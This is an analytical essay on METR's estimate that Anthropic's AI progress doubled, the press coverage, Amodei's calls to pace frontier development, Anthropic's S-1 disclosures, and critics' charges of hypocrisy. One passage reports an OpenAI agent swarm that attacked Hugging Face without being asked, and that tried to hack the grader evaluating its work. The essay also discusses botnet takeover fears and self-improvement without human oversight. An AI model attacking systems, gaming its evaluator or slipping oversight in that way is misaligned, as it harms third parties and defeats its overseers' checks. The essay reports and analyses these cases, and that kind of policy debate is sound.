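Other writers treated METR's assessment as news about AI research and left Amodei out of it. The day after publication, EconoTimes ran a headline saying "benchmark progress" had accelerated 1.9-fold. That wording is narrower than AP's "AI development" and closer to what METR measured. EconoTimes's summary was mostly about how uncertain the estimate and its cause were. ARY News, the Pakistani broadcaster that Alcolea links to for METR's view on computing power, also led with the models' faster improvement and the use of AI to help develop them.

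Lorica, who writes the data and AI newsletter Gradient Flow, covered more of the caveats in a few paragraphs than AP did. He reported how much the estimate varied with METR's choices in the analysis, and how far it fell once other developers' models were included. He still thought the central finding was significant. He focused on regulation, particularly what should count as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. He did not mention Amodei's appeal or the listing.

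On 10 November, Brinsa drew a different contrast, between what Anthropic had told the public in August about its acceleration and what it had written in the private version of its Risk Report. He set the speed-up itself aside because in September Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. This usefully corrects the "despite" version. Amodei had based his call to slow down on the claim that AI was accelerating AI research, so METR's finding did not expose something he had denied. AP had also reported the problem with the Risk Report, including METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, but only far down in its story.

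The table compares the coverage. For ABC News, Scripps News, Qué! and EconoTimes it describes the headline and summary.

| Coverage | What it set the finding against | Numbers and caveats | How it put the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani (AP) | Amodei's calls; the coming listing | Around 2x; well-specified tasks, redactions, disagreement within METR | Left to the reader ("amid") |
| ABC News | Amodei's calls | 2x, without "around" | Strongly implied ("despite") |
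| KSL, key takeaways | Amodei's call; the coming listing | "Twice as fast", applied to acceleration | Stated, and credited to METR |
| Scripps News | Slowdown calls, in the headline only | Around 2x | Left to the reader |
| Alcolea (Xataka) | Amodei's call; the company's accounts | 1.9x; 1.3x to 3x; 80%; well-defined tasks | Stated in the headline ("but") |
| Qué! | Anthropic's call; the redactions | 1.9x | Strongly implied ("just when") |
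| EconoTimes | Nothing | 1.9x; cause uncertain | No contrast |
| Lorica | Nothing | About 2x; 1.1x to 2.9x; 1.4x; 80%; redactions | No contrast |
| Brinsa | Anthropic's public account of its speed | About 2x on well-specified tasks | A gap between public and private reports |

Some of the outlets that gave the most numbers also drew the contrast. Alcolea, for example, had the bluntest headline and one of the fuller accounts of the measurement.

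### The share sale and the amended filing

Journalists were contrasting Amodei's appeal with the listing well before anyone outside Anthropic and METR knew about the doubling. On 20 September, eight days after the essay, the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *¿Debe Anthropic hacer una pausa en una posible salida a bolsa* (2026) asked in its headline whether Anthropic should pause a possible $2 trillion offering. Its summary described a company that wanted to slow AI development in the middle of a panic attack over safety. Calls for a pause usually concern AI itself rather than a share sale. METR's estimate later added a figure to the contrast journalists had already drawn.

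The amended S-1 linked the finding to the sale more directly, because in it Anthropic warned potential shareholders about the same phenomenon that METR was about to report. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 2 November, three days before METR published. In new risk-factor language on its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

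AP's story on the assessment mentions the listing but not this warning. The reporters who cited the amended filing used it for other purposes, and most wrote before METR's report came out. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, cited the filing mainly for the accounts. Third-quarter revenue had reached almost $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, but Anthropic had gone from an operating profit to a loss. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion. Rijo also reported the passage on acceleration, explaining it to lay readers as AI that might soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

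TechCrunch covered the warning on the day of the filing. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, retold that report for the news site El-Balad and added Anthropic's statement that current models had not crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, which could happen with human researchers still in charge, though readers could take the label "RSI threshold" to mean AI building its successors without people.

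*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, came closest to explaining why this should matter to investors. 杨 read the disclosure both as a way for Anthropic to stress its technical lead and as a warning to investors that faster research could bring new safety constraints and so affect how quickly the company could commercialise its models. The article also relayed Anthropic's statement that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. 杨 added a worry that the English-language stories about METR did not raise. If AI makes research more efficient, the cost and price of using AI models may also fall faster, and the companies that make them may not keep the value they create. Fast progress could therefore hurt shareholders as well as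 help them, although much of the talk about a conflict between safety and the share sale assumes it is simply good for them.

Anthropic cautioned on the cover of the amended filing that the information in it was incomplete and might change. It revised the passage on acceleration in a second amendment on 10 November, stating that it had now determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) quoted both amendments in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article for the Future Shock newsletter, and compared the new determination with the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In that report, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner concluded that both statements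 could be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go.

A reporter who wanted to connect METR's finding with the share sale could have used these passages instead of relying on dates. The figures don't match exactly, because METR's doubling covers acceleration from all causes, and the part due to AI, based on its 80% guess, is about 1.7x or 1.8x, somewhat less than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. But the comparison would have shown that Anthropic was telling investors about its acceleration in the same weeks that headlines contrasted that acceleration with its chief executive's words.

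## Anthropic's view: the industry must slow down together

In essays of 12 September and 30 November 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Headlines reduced his appeal to a request to slow down, but he also opposed a halt and expected much of the slowdown to come from agreements and laws that Anthropic could not bring about alone.

### Why he changed his mind

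In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This was a new position for him. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) recalls that in January Amodei already regarded AI as an existential risk but thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down.

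One reason he changed his mind was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered a good deal when Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, though METR's average can't confirm a jump in the summer.

His other reason was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI startup Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. According to Amodei, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating its work.

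The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also refused to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, since milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

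His two reasons strengthen each other. Alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, takes time. If capabilities advance faster and alignment doesn't, models become dangerous before anyone knows how to make them safe. Amodei had long favoured spending more on safety, but he now thought capabilities also had to grow more slowly.

### Slower, but not stopped

Amodei wrote that pacing would mean companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. It would not mean halting model training or technical progress, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". An AI company's continued training and release of better models therefore does not by itself go against what he asked.

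*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing the speed of AI progress, going faster when security and society's defences are in good shape and slower when they aren't. A pause, by contrast, stops progress and then lets it resume, possibly in worse circumstances. Leicht likes the idea of pacing but complains that no one knows what it means in practice. This makes Anthropic harder to judge. Amodei clearly wanted AI to advance more slowly than it was advancing in September, but without a target speed, nobody can say how much slower would have been enough.

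He did say he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Unless those levels are several years away, that would require a large slowdown. If models would reach them in twelve months at the present pace, adding a year would mean halving the pace, which at Anthropic would undo the entire acceleration that METR estimated. If models would reach them in six months, adding a year would mean going at a third of the present pace. These periods come from his forecast about the swarm, and he may have had a later danger in mind.

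Others had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thought it made little sense then. He always asked what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to solve the alignment problems of later models would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. The models of 2026 do show such behaviour, so researchers can observe it and test remedies. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* quotes the passage of the essay in which Amodei proposed using the time to advance interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tighten operational security and build models whose alignment developers can trust more.

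This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later rather than earlier. It is less clear why September 2026 was the right moment, since researchers will presumably learn even more from next year's models. Amodei would probably answer that those models may be too dangerous to learn from.

A more serious disagreement is over whether a year or two would be enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts it, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so on this view a slowdown within the United States can't provide enough time, and an international agreement is probably necessary.

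### Three steps and who must take them

Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. The main difference between them is who has to act.

Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators by itself, and it committed to doing so at once. These evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted governments to require other leading developers to admit them too. He considered evaluators the key to verifying any later promise to slow down, though they don't slow development themselves. A company that can't check whether its rivals are slowing down has little reason to trust an agreement with them.

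"Democratic coordination" would require leading developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could look like such a restriction. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggests another way to structure talks on AI safety. Common safety standards would probably raise fewer legal problems than a shared limit on the pace of development, so the law is a better excuse for not agreeing on pace than for not cooperating at all.

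"Global coordination" is a job for governments. The United States and other democracies would try to reach what agreements they can with authoritarian states, paying close attention to verifying compliance. In November Amodei described this step more specifically as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place. He also welcomed White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

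The "we" in Amodei's call to slow down therefore means the industry, or even the world, though readers could easily take it to mean Anthropic because he is its chief executive. In September, he committed the company to taking only one of the three steps on its own, the one on evaluators. Puel describes this as the first time an AI laboratory had committed to such measures without coordination, and also calls them modest.

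### The Race to the Top

Amodei is calling for a slowdown while running one of the fastest AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains this with the theory behind Anthropic's founding, which he calls the "Race to the Top". The theory is that a company that takes safety seriously and succeeds commercially can change how its rivals behave. They can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to keep attracting good staff.

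He gives hiring as an example. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

The best recent evidence for the theory is probably OpenAI's response to the commitment to independent evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the day the September essay appeared. Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The theory predicts this response, but promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident.

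Amodei also admits the main weakness of the Race to the Top. The strategy works better for a company in the lead, which can do more to pull the others up, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall. He writes that the company many times gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

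The theory thus already accepts Anthropic's faster development as a drawback. How much acceleration it can justify depends on how much safer the other companies become and whether Anthropic has to lead at all. In a footnote, Amodei concedes that a company that isn't in front can still have this effect to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) draws on this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes, then speeding up the whole field to spread them isn't worth it, especially when a company could spread them from second place.

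### Why he rejects a pause

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Fear of authoritarian states was also why he thought in January that slowing down was impossible. That fear is a stronger reason against a long pause than against a modest slowdown, because a country with a lead can lose some of it and still be ahead. In Mowshowitz's summary of his reply to the worry about China, the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

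Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry, arguing that a pause in AI research would show China that the United States was serious. American negotiators could then try very hard for an international agreement. Development should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The disagreement is largely about whether China would slow down if the United States did. China's first public response was not encouraging. White reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused American organisations of "fearmongering", and that China had no plans to slow its AI development. But China was responding to an essay, and might have responded differently to an actual pause.

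### Five principles for a law

By late November Amodei wanted legislation, and he outlined five principles for it. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the second essay, that the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those that build the most capable models.

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
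- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
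- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

These rules would cover how companies use AI internally. A law that covers only products on sale would miss the models a company uses for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement happens.

Lifland supports the first three principles but thinks the last is the wrong tool for now, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether safety has kept up with capability.

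Amodei would leave AI companies open to stricter state rules and to lawsuits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also says, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A company that wanted regulation mostly for its own protection would probably have asked for a federal law that limited state rules and shielded compliant companies from liability.

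### What the speed limit would restrict

The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to METR's finding because it targets the process that METR thought caused most of the acceleration. In a passage that Lifland quotes at length, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build its own successor, without human intervention or understanding. He says that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

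To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable.

Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March and has to wait 90 days. Until 30 May, its researchers could not use the new model to design or train a more capable successor. As worded, the rule would still allow them to design and train the successor during that time with their older models, and it would allow the company to sell the new model or use it for safety research.

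So the rule would delay each turn of the loop without forbidding any of it. When the wait ends, the company could use the model for any kind of AI research, and only the other rules, or a longer wait, would be left to prevent full RSI. Still, going by METR's pilot experiment with two Claude models, a company that had to work with its previous model for three months could lose a real advantage. The delay would also give evaluators time to examine a model before it influences the next.

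Lifland estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland calls the assumption that the rule would cover every small improvement generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. A speed limit of 60 to 90 days would therefore provide only part of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

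### How rivals and lawmakers responded

Leading figures in the industry quickly welcomed the September essay. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also responded favourably. White reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought parts of the plan should be re-examined. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent safety evaluations but warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI. Parekh counts Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter.

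These statements show that Amodei was not alone in wanting a coordinated slowdown, but agreeing that everyone should slow down didn't commit anyone to doing so. Karpf objected to leaving the matter to the companies at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He argued that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

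In Washington the response was slower and more divided. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days after the essay that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Some lawmakers wanted to move faster, and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Others thought pacing AI development was too weak a measure and, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026), called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. The companies didn't fully agree on a route through Congress either. Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*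 (2026) found OpenAI the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

Lifland and Mowshowitz both welcomed parts of the November essay while asking for more. Terry (2026) is therefore a little too sweeping in writing, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that the essay met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### What Anthropic took on alone

Across the two essays, Amodei committed Anthropic to the following without waiting for anyone else:

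- Anthropic gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. It had begun working with them by the time of the second essay.
- It tries a 14-day version of the waiting period, one of several voluntary steps that, according to Parekh, Amodei presents as experiments and not as permanent commitments.
- It stops if it comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. Anthropic would judge for itself whether that point had come.

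Other parts of the plan depend on other people:

- A shared limit on the speed of progress needs an agreement among companies in democratic countries, probably with government support.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days is a proposal for legislation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, concludes that Amodei won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14 days over time.
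- Compulsory testing, binding capability thresholds and the government's power to block a model need a law.
- Coordination with China needs both governments.

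## The view that Anthropic does the opposite of what it asks

Most of Amodei's plan depends on rivals or governments acting first, and his critics see no good reason for Anthropic to wait for them. The complaint predates his essays. When Anthropic first raised the idea of a pause in June, Scientific American noted that the company was calling for a slowdown in a race in which "it remains a front-runner".

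### The argument, premise by premise

At its strongest, the charge runs like this:

1. Amodei says that AI companies must improve the capabilities of their models more slowly.
2. Anthropic controls how fast it improves its own models.
3. Anthropic now improves them about twice as fast as it used to.
4. So Anthropic's conduct contradicts its chief executive's call.

The premises are fairly well supported. Amodei did write that "we must slow the pace". Anthropic has conceded that it controls its own speed, writing in June that a pause by a single company "is achievable immediately". It also showed this in November, when, according to Lotz, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. No security incident forced the delay. METR's estimate of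 the doubling is uncertain, but even the low end of its range is faster than before.

The argument is weakest where it draws its conclusion, because "We must slow" can mean either that each company must slow down whatever the others do or that the companies must slow down together. Anthropic's speed contradicts only the first meaning, and Amodei mostly meant the second.

However, some of his reasons don't depend on what rivals do. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", because it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Anthropic's models would pose that risk even if the company had no competitors. He also wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, and he didn't make this conditional on what other companies do. A company that believes these things about its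 own models has some reason to slow down even if others don't.

Critics have used this argument to make three charges: that Anthropic broke a promise, that it asks others to do what it doesn't do itself, and that it doesn't mean what it says. Critics often combine these charges, but each needs different evidence.

### Breaking a promise

To show that Anthropic broke its word, a critic would have to show that it committed to slowing down and carried on after the commitment's conditions were met. Anthropic came closest to such a commitment in *When AI builds itself*, where it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier did the same and developers could verify that others around the world had really slowed or stopped. This is an expectation rather than a commitment, and neither condition has been met.

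In July Amodei signed a statement with more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement did not commit Anthropic to anything. In September, however, he made a firm commitment to embedded evaluators, and the company has begun to carry it out.

This is therefore the weakest of the charges. The word "despite" in the ABC News summary hints at a broken promise, but the summary contrasts the doubling with a call to slow down, not a promise to do so. Karpf comes closer, but he is making a prediction when he calls Amodei's proposals "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". Later events could prove him right, for example if Anthropic sent the evaluators away or used a new frontier model for capabilities research before its 14-day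 wait was over.

### Asking of others what one does not do

Anthropic is hypocritical in this sense if it asks its rivals to do something that it declines to do in the same circumstances, whether or not it ever promised to do it. Amodei asked for everyone to slow down together, and Anthropic hasn't refused to do that. If he had asked OpenAI to slow down alone, Anthropic's own speed would be enough to show hypocrisy.

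A looser version of the charge was already common in the summer. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the objections to the July statement, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work "it could theoretically stop itself". The newsletter said all the objections had merit.

Häggström's version is harder to answer because it compares one waiting period with another. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, which he finds so inadequate that he is nearly speechless.

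On the same assumptions, the legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. All these figures are probably too high, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits, and Lifland's estimate for the legal version is far lower. But even without that assumption, Amodei is asking for a law four to six times as strict as the rule Anthropic has accepted voluntarily.

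One defence of Anthropic is that a legally required wait would bind every developer, so none would fall behind by obeying it. Häggström rejects this, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the destruction, "and do so unconditionally". How persuasive this is depends mostly on how likely one thinks the disaster is, and Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small.

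But a milder form of the objection depends on the purpose of the waiting period, not on a high probability of disaster. One company waiting alone may achieve little if the purpose is to slow the whole field, but the wait is useful at any company that observes it if the purpose is to give people time to examine a model before it shapes its successor. If that examination takes 60 days, 14 days are too few for Anthropic's models regardless of what OpenAI does. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and "a first small step", which suggests that he recognizes the shortfall but doesn't explain why the first step should be this small.

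### Insincerity

Anthropic's speed is poor evidence of whether Amodei is sincere, because a company that wanted a joint slowdown might well move at full speed until it got one, as would a company that was only pretending to want one. To tell them apart, one would want to know whether the company lobbies against the rules it praises in public, says something different in private, or has turned down a workable agreement.

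Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a similar argument about OpenAI. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Bores accused technology companies of having long paid lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits.

Mikhail Samin makes similar allegations on the forum LessWrong. He says Anthropic lobbied against regulation and mostly did not support SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He also says its representatives do not "honestly tell the governments what the situation is like". Such conduct would support the charge of insincerity, but Samin gives his own account of it and tells employees to ask for themselves. The case would be much stronger if officials confirmed what he says about their conversations with Anthropic.

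Other critics point to motive. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, regards Anthropic's alarming statements as its marketing: "It is the product." Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, is gentler and says the company may be right this time, but calls it "pretty convenient" if competitors paused while Anthropic kept taking in billions. On LessWrong, Amadori accuses AI companies of hedging to "play both sides of the PR game". Anthropic did hedge its June statement, but someone who sincerely favoured a slowdown only on certain conditions would have to hedge too.

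In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This fits Amodei, who dates his work on AI risk to 2016, five years before he founded Anthropic. Alexander adds that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more.

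This is good evidence that Amodei's fear is real, but weaker evidence that he wants to slow down, because someone can fear a technology for years and still think building it quickly is the best response. As recently as January, he believed slowing down was impossible.

Anthropic's filing is more revealing because it was written for investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. That is hard to reconcile with "very carefully, if at all". But recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of practices, and in its amended filing the company said it had no plans to let Claude build its successors without substantial human oversight. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic told investors it would admit evaluators but would not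 pace frontier development on its own, which is much the same as what it told the public.

### What slowing down alone would achieve

Anthropic's main reply is that a slowdown by one company does little good. Commentators quoted a version of this argument after the September essay. Stephen Downes (2026), for instance, took it from the newsletter The Deep View when he questioned whether Amodei's measures fitted the danger. The statement comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic's own research institute and published on 4 June, three months before the essay. They argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. They also warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up.

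Favaro and Clark wrote that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, which means it could still accomplish something.

Suppose firm A is three months ahead of firm B, and each normally makes one month of progress per month. If B starts at 0 and A at 3, then after a year at normal speed B is at 12 and A is at 15. If A alone halves its pace for that year, it reaches only 9, while B still reaches 12. B ends three months ahead, and the frontier is at 12 instead of 15, three months behind where it would have been. If both firms halve their pace, A reaches 9 and B reaches 6, so A keeps its lead and the frontier is six months behind where it would have been.

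All of this assumes that B's pace does not depend on A's, which is doubtful. The last two rows of the table raise and lower B's speed by a quarter, an amount chosen only for illustration.

| What happens for a year | A ends at | B ends at | In front | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm slows | 15 | 12 | A by 3 months | None |
| A halves its pace, B carries on as before | 9 | 12 | B by 3 months | 3 months |
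| Both halve their pace | 9 | 6 | A by 3 months | 6 months |
| A halves its pace, B has less to learn from and slows by a quarter | 9 | 9 | Level | 6 months |
| A halves its pace, B races and speeds up by a quarter | 9 | 15 | B by 6 months | None |

If B learns from A by reading its research, hiring its staff or copying what its models can do, A's restraint also slows B. In the example, a moderate effect of this kind delays the frontier as much as an agreement would. But if B attracts A's investors and customers and uses their money to buy more computing power, A may give up its lead without delaying the frontier.

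Anthropic's statements give some support to the idea that rivals learn from it. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly for this reason, and Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the field. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If so, Anthropic would achieve more by slowing down on its own than the simple version of the example suggests. Probably some rivals would lose a source of ideas and others would gain customers, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

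If only Anthropic slowed down, the first company to pass it would most likely be another American one, so the fear of China matters less here. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers worry about losing the lead to China if the United States slows down alone. China becomes the main obstacle once the American companies have agreed to slow down together.

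### Spending a lead

Even on the unfavourable assumption that B ignores A, the example concedes something to the critics. A leader can delay the frontier by as much as its lead. After six months at half speed, A and B are level, and the frontier is already three months late. The second six months cost A its place and delay nothing further. In general, the delay from slowing down alone is

the smaller of L and (1 − s) × T

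where L is the leader's lead, s is the fraction of its normal pace that it keeps, and T is how long it slows down. A could get the same three months by stopping completely for three months and then starting again, level with B.

Amodei accepts that delays of this size matter. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of A's lead. The comparison is rough, because a company can keep improving its methods while it waits to start pretraining.

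Anthropic may also have a smaller lead than critics assume. Karpf wrote in September that it was winning the race, but by late October Mowshowitz described a rough patch in the relative quality of its models and called OpenAI's Astra impressive. If Anthropic is level with OpenAI, L is zero, and slowing down alone would not delay the frontier unless OpenAI reacted. Slowing down could still make Anthropic's own models safer.

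In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way for a company to use a lead without giving up on the race. The company would announce that it had stopped capabilities research and move the staff doing it to alignment and products. If others didn't follow, it would resume. In terms of the example, A risks a few months of its lead for a chance that B joins in, which would at least double the delay. Irving admits that companies would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, and that they don't usually act on such evidence.

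A more serious objection is that a lead can be used only once, and September 2026 may have been too early. The blogger Scott Alexander argued along these lines in an essay against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so if things go well, it will most likely be with the race continuing and careful companies doing as well as they can. In that case a lead is valuable, because a careful company can use it to work on safety when its models are most dangerous. Mowshowitz rejects much of the essay but calls the point that a global pause will probably fail Alexander's strongest. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, similarly argues that companies can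 take costly precautions only if they are ahead.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that this plan works out the same as a frankly nationalist one, because both begin from the belief that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should speed up. Nearly every developer can believe this of itself, so a rule that lets the good guys speed up lets nearly everyone race. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander has since repeated that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

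Amodei may not be able to use Alexander's argument. In his November essay he denied that the Race to the Top is a hurry to finish safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe version. His stated reason for staying ahead is influence over other companies, which Anthropic might keep even if it lost a few months of its lead.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf's objection would apply even if Anthropic were consistent. He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, though he thinks the concern comes second to commercial ambition. He asks why the head of an AI company should decide how fast AI develops. Even a sincere chief executive can be wrong, be replaced, or come under pressure to compromise good intentions.

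He tests this on the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, he points out. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such power. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company, and if they are paid as well, the money will come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team shows that the worry is realistic.

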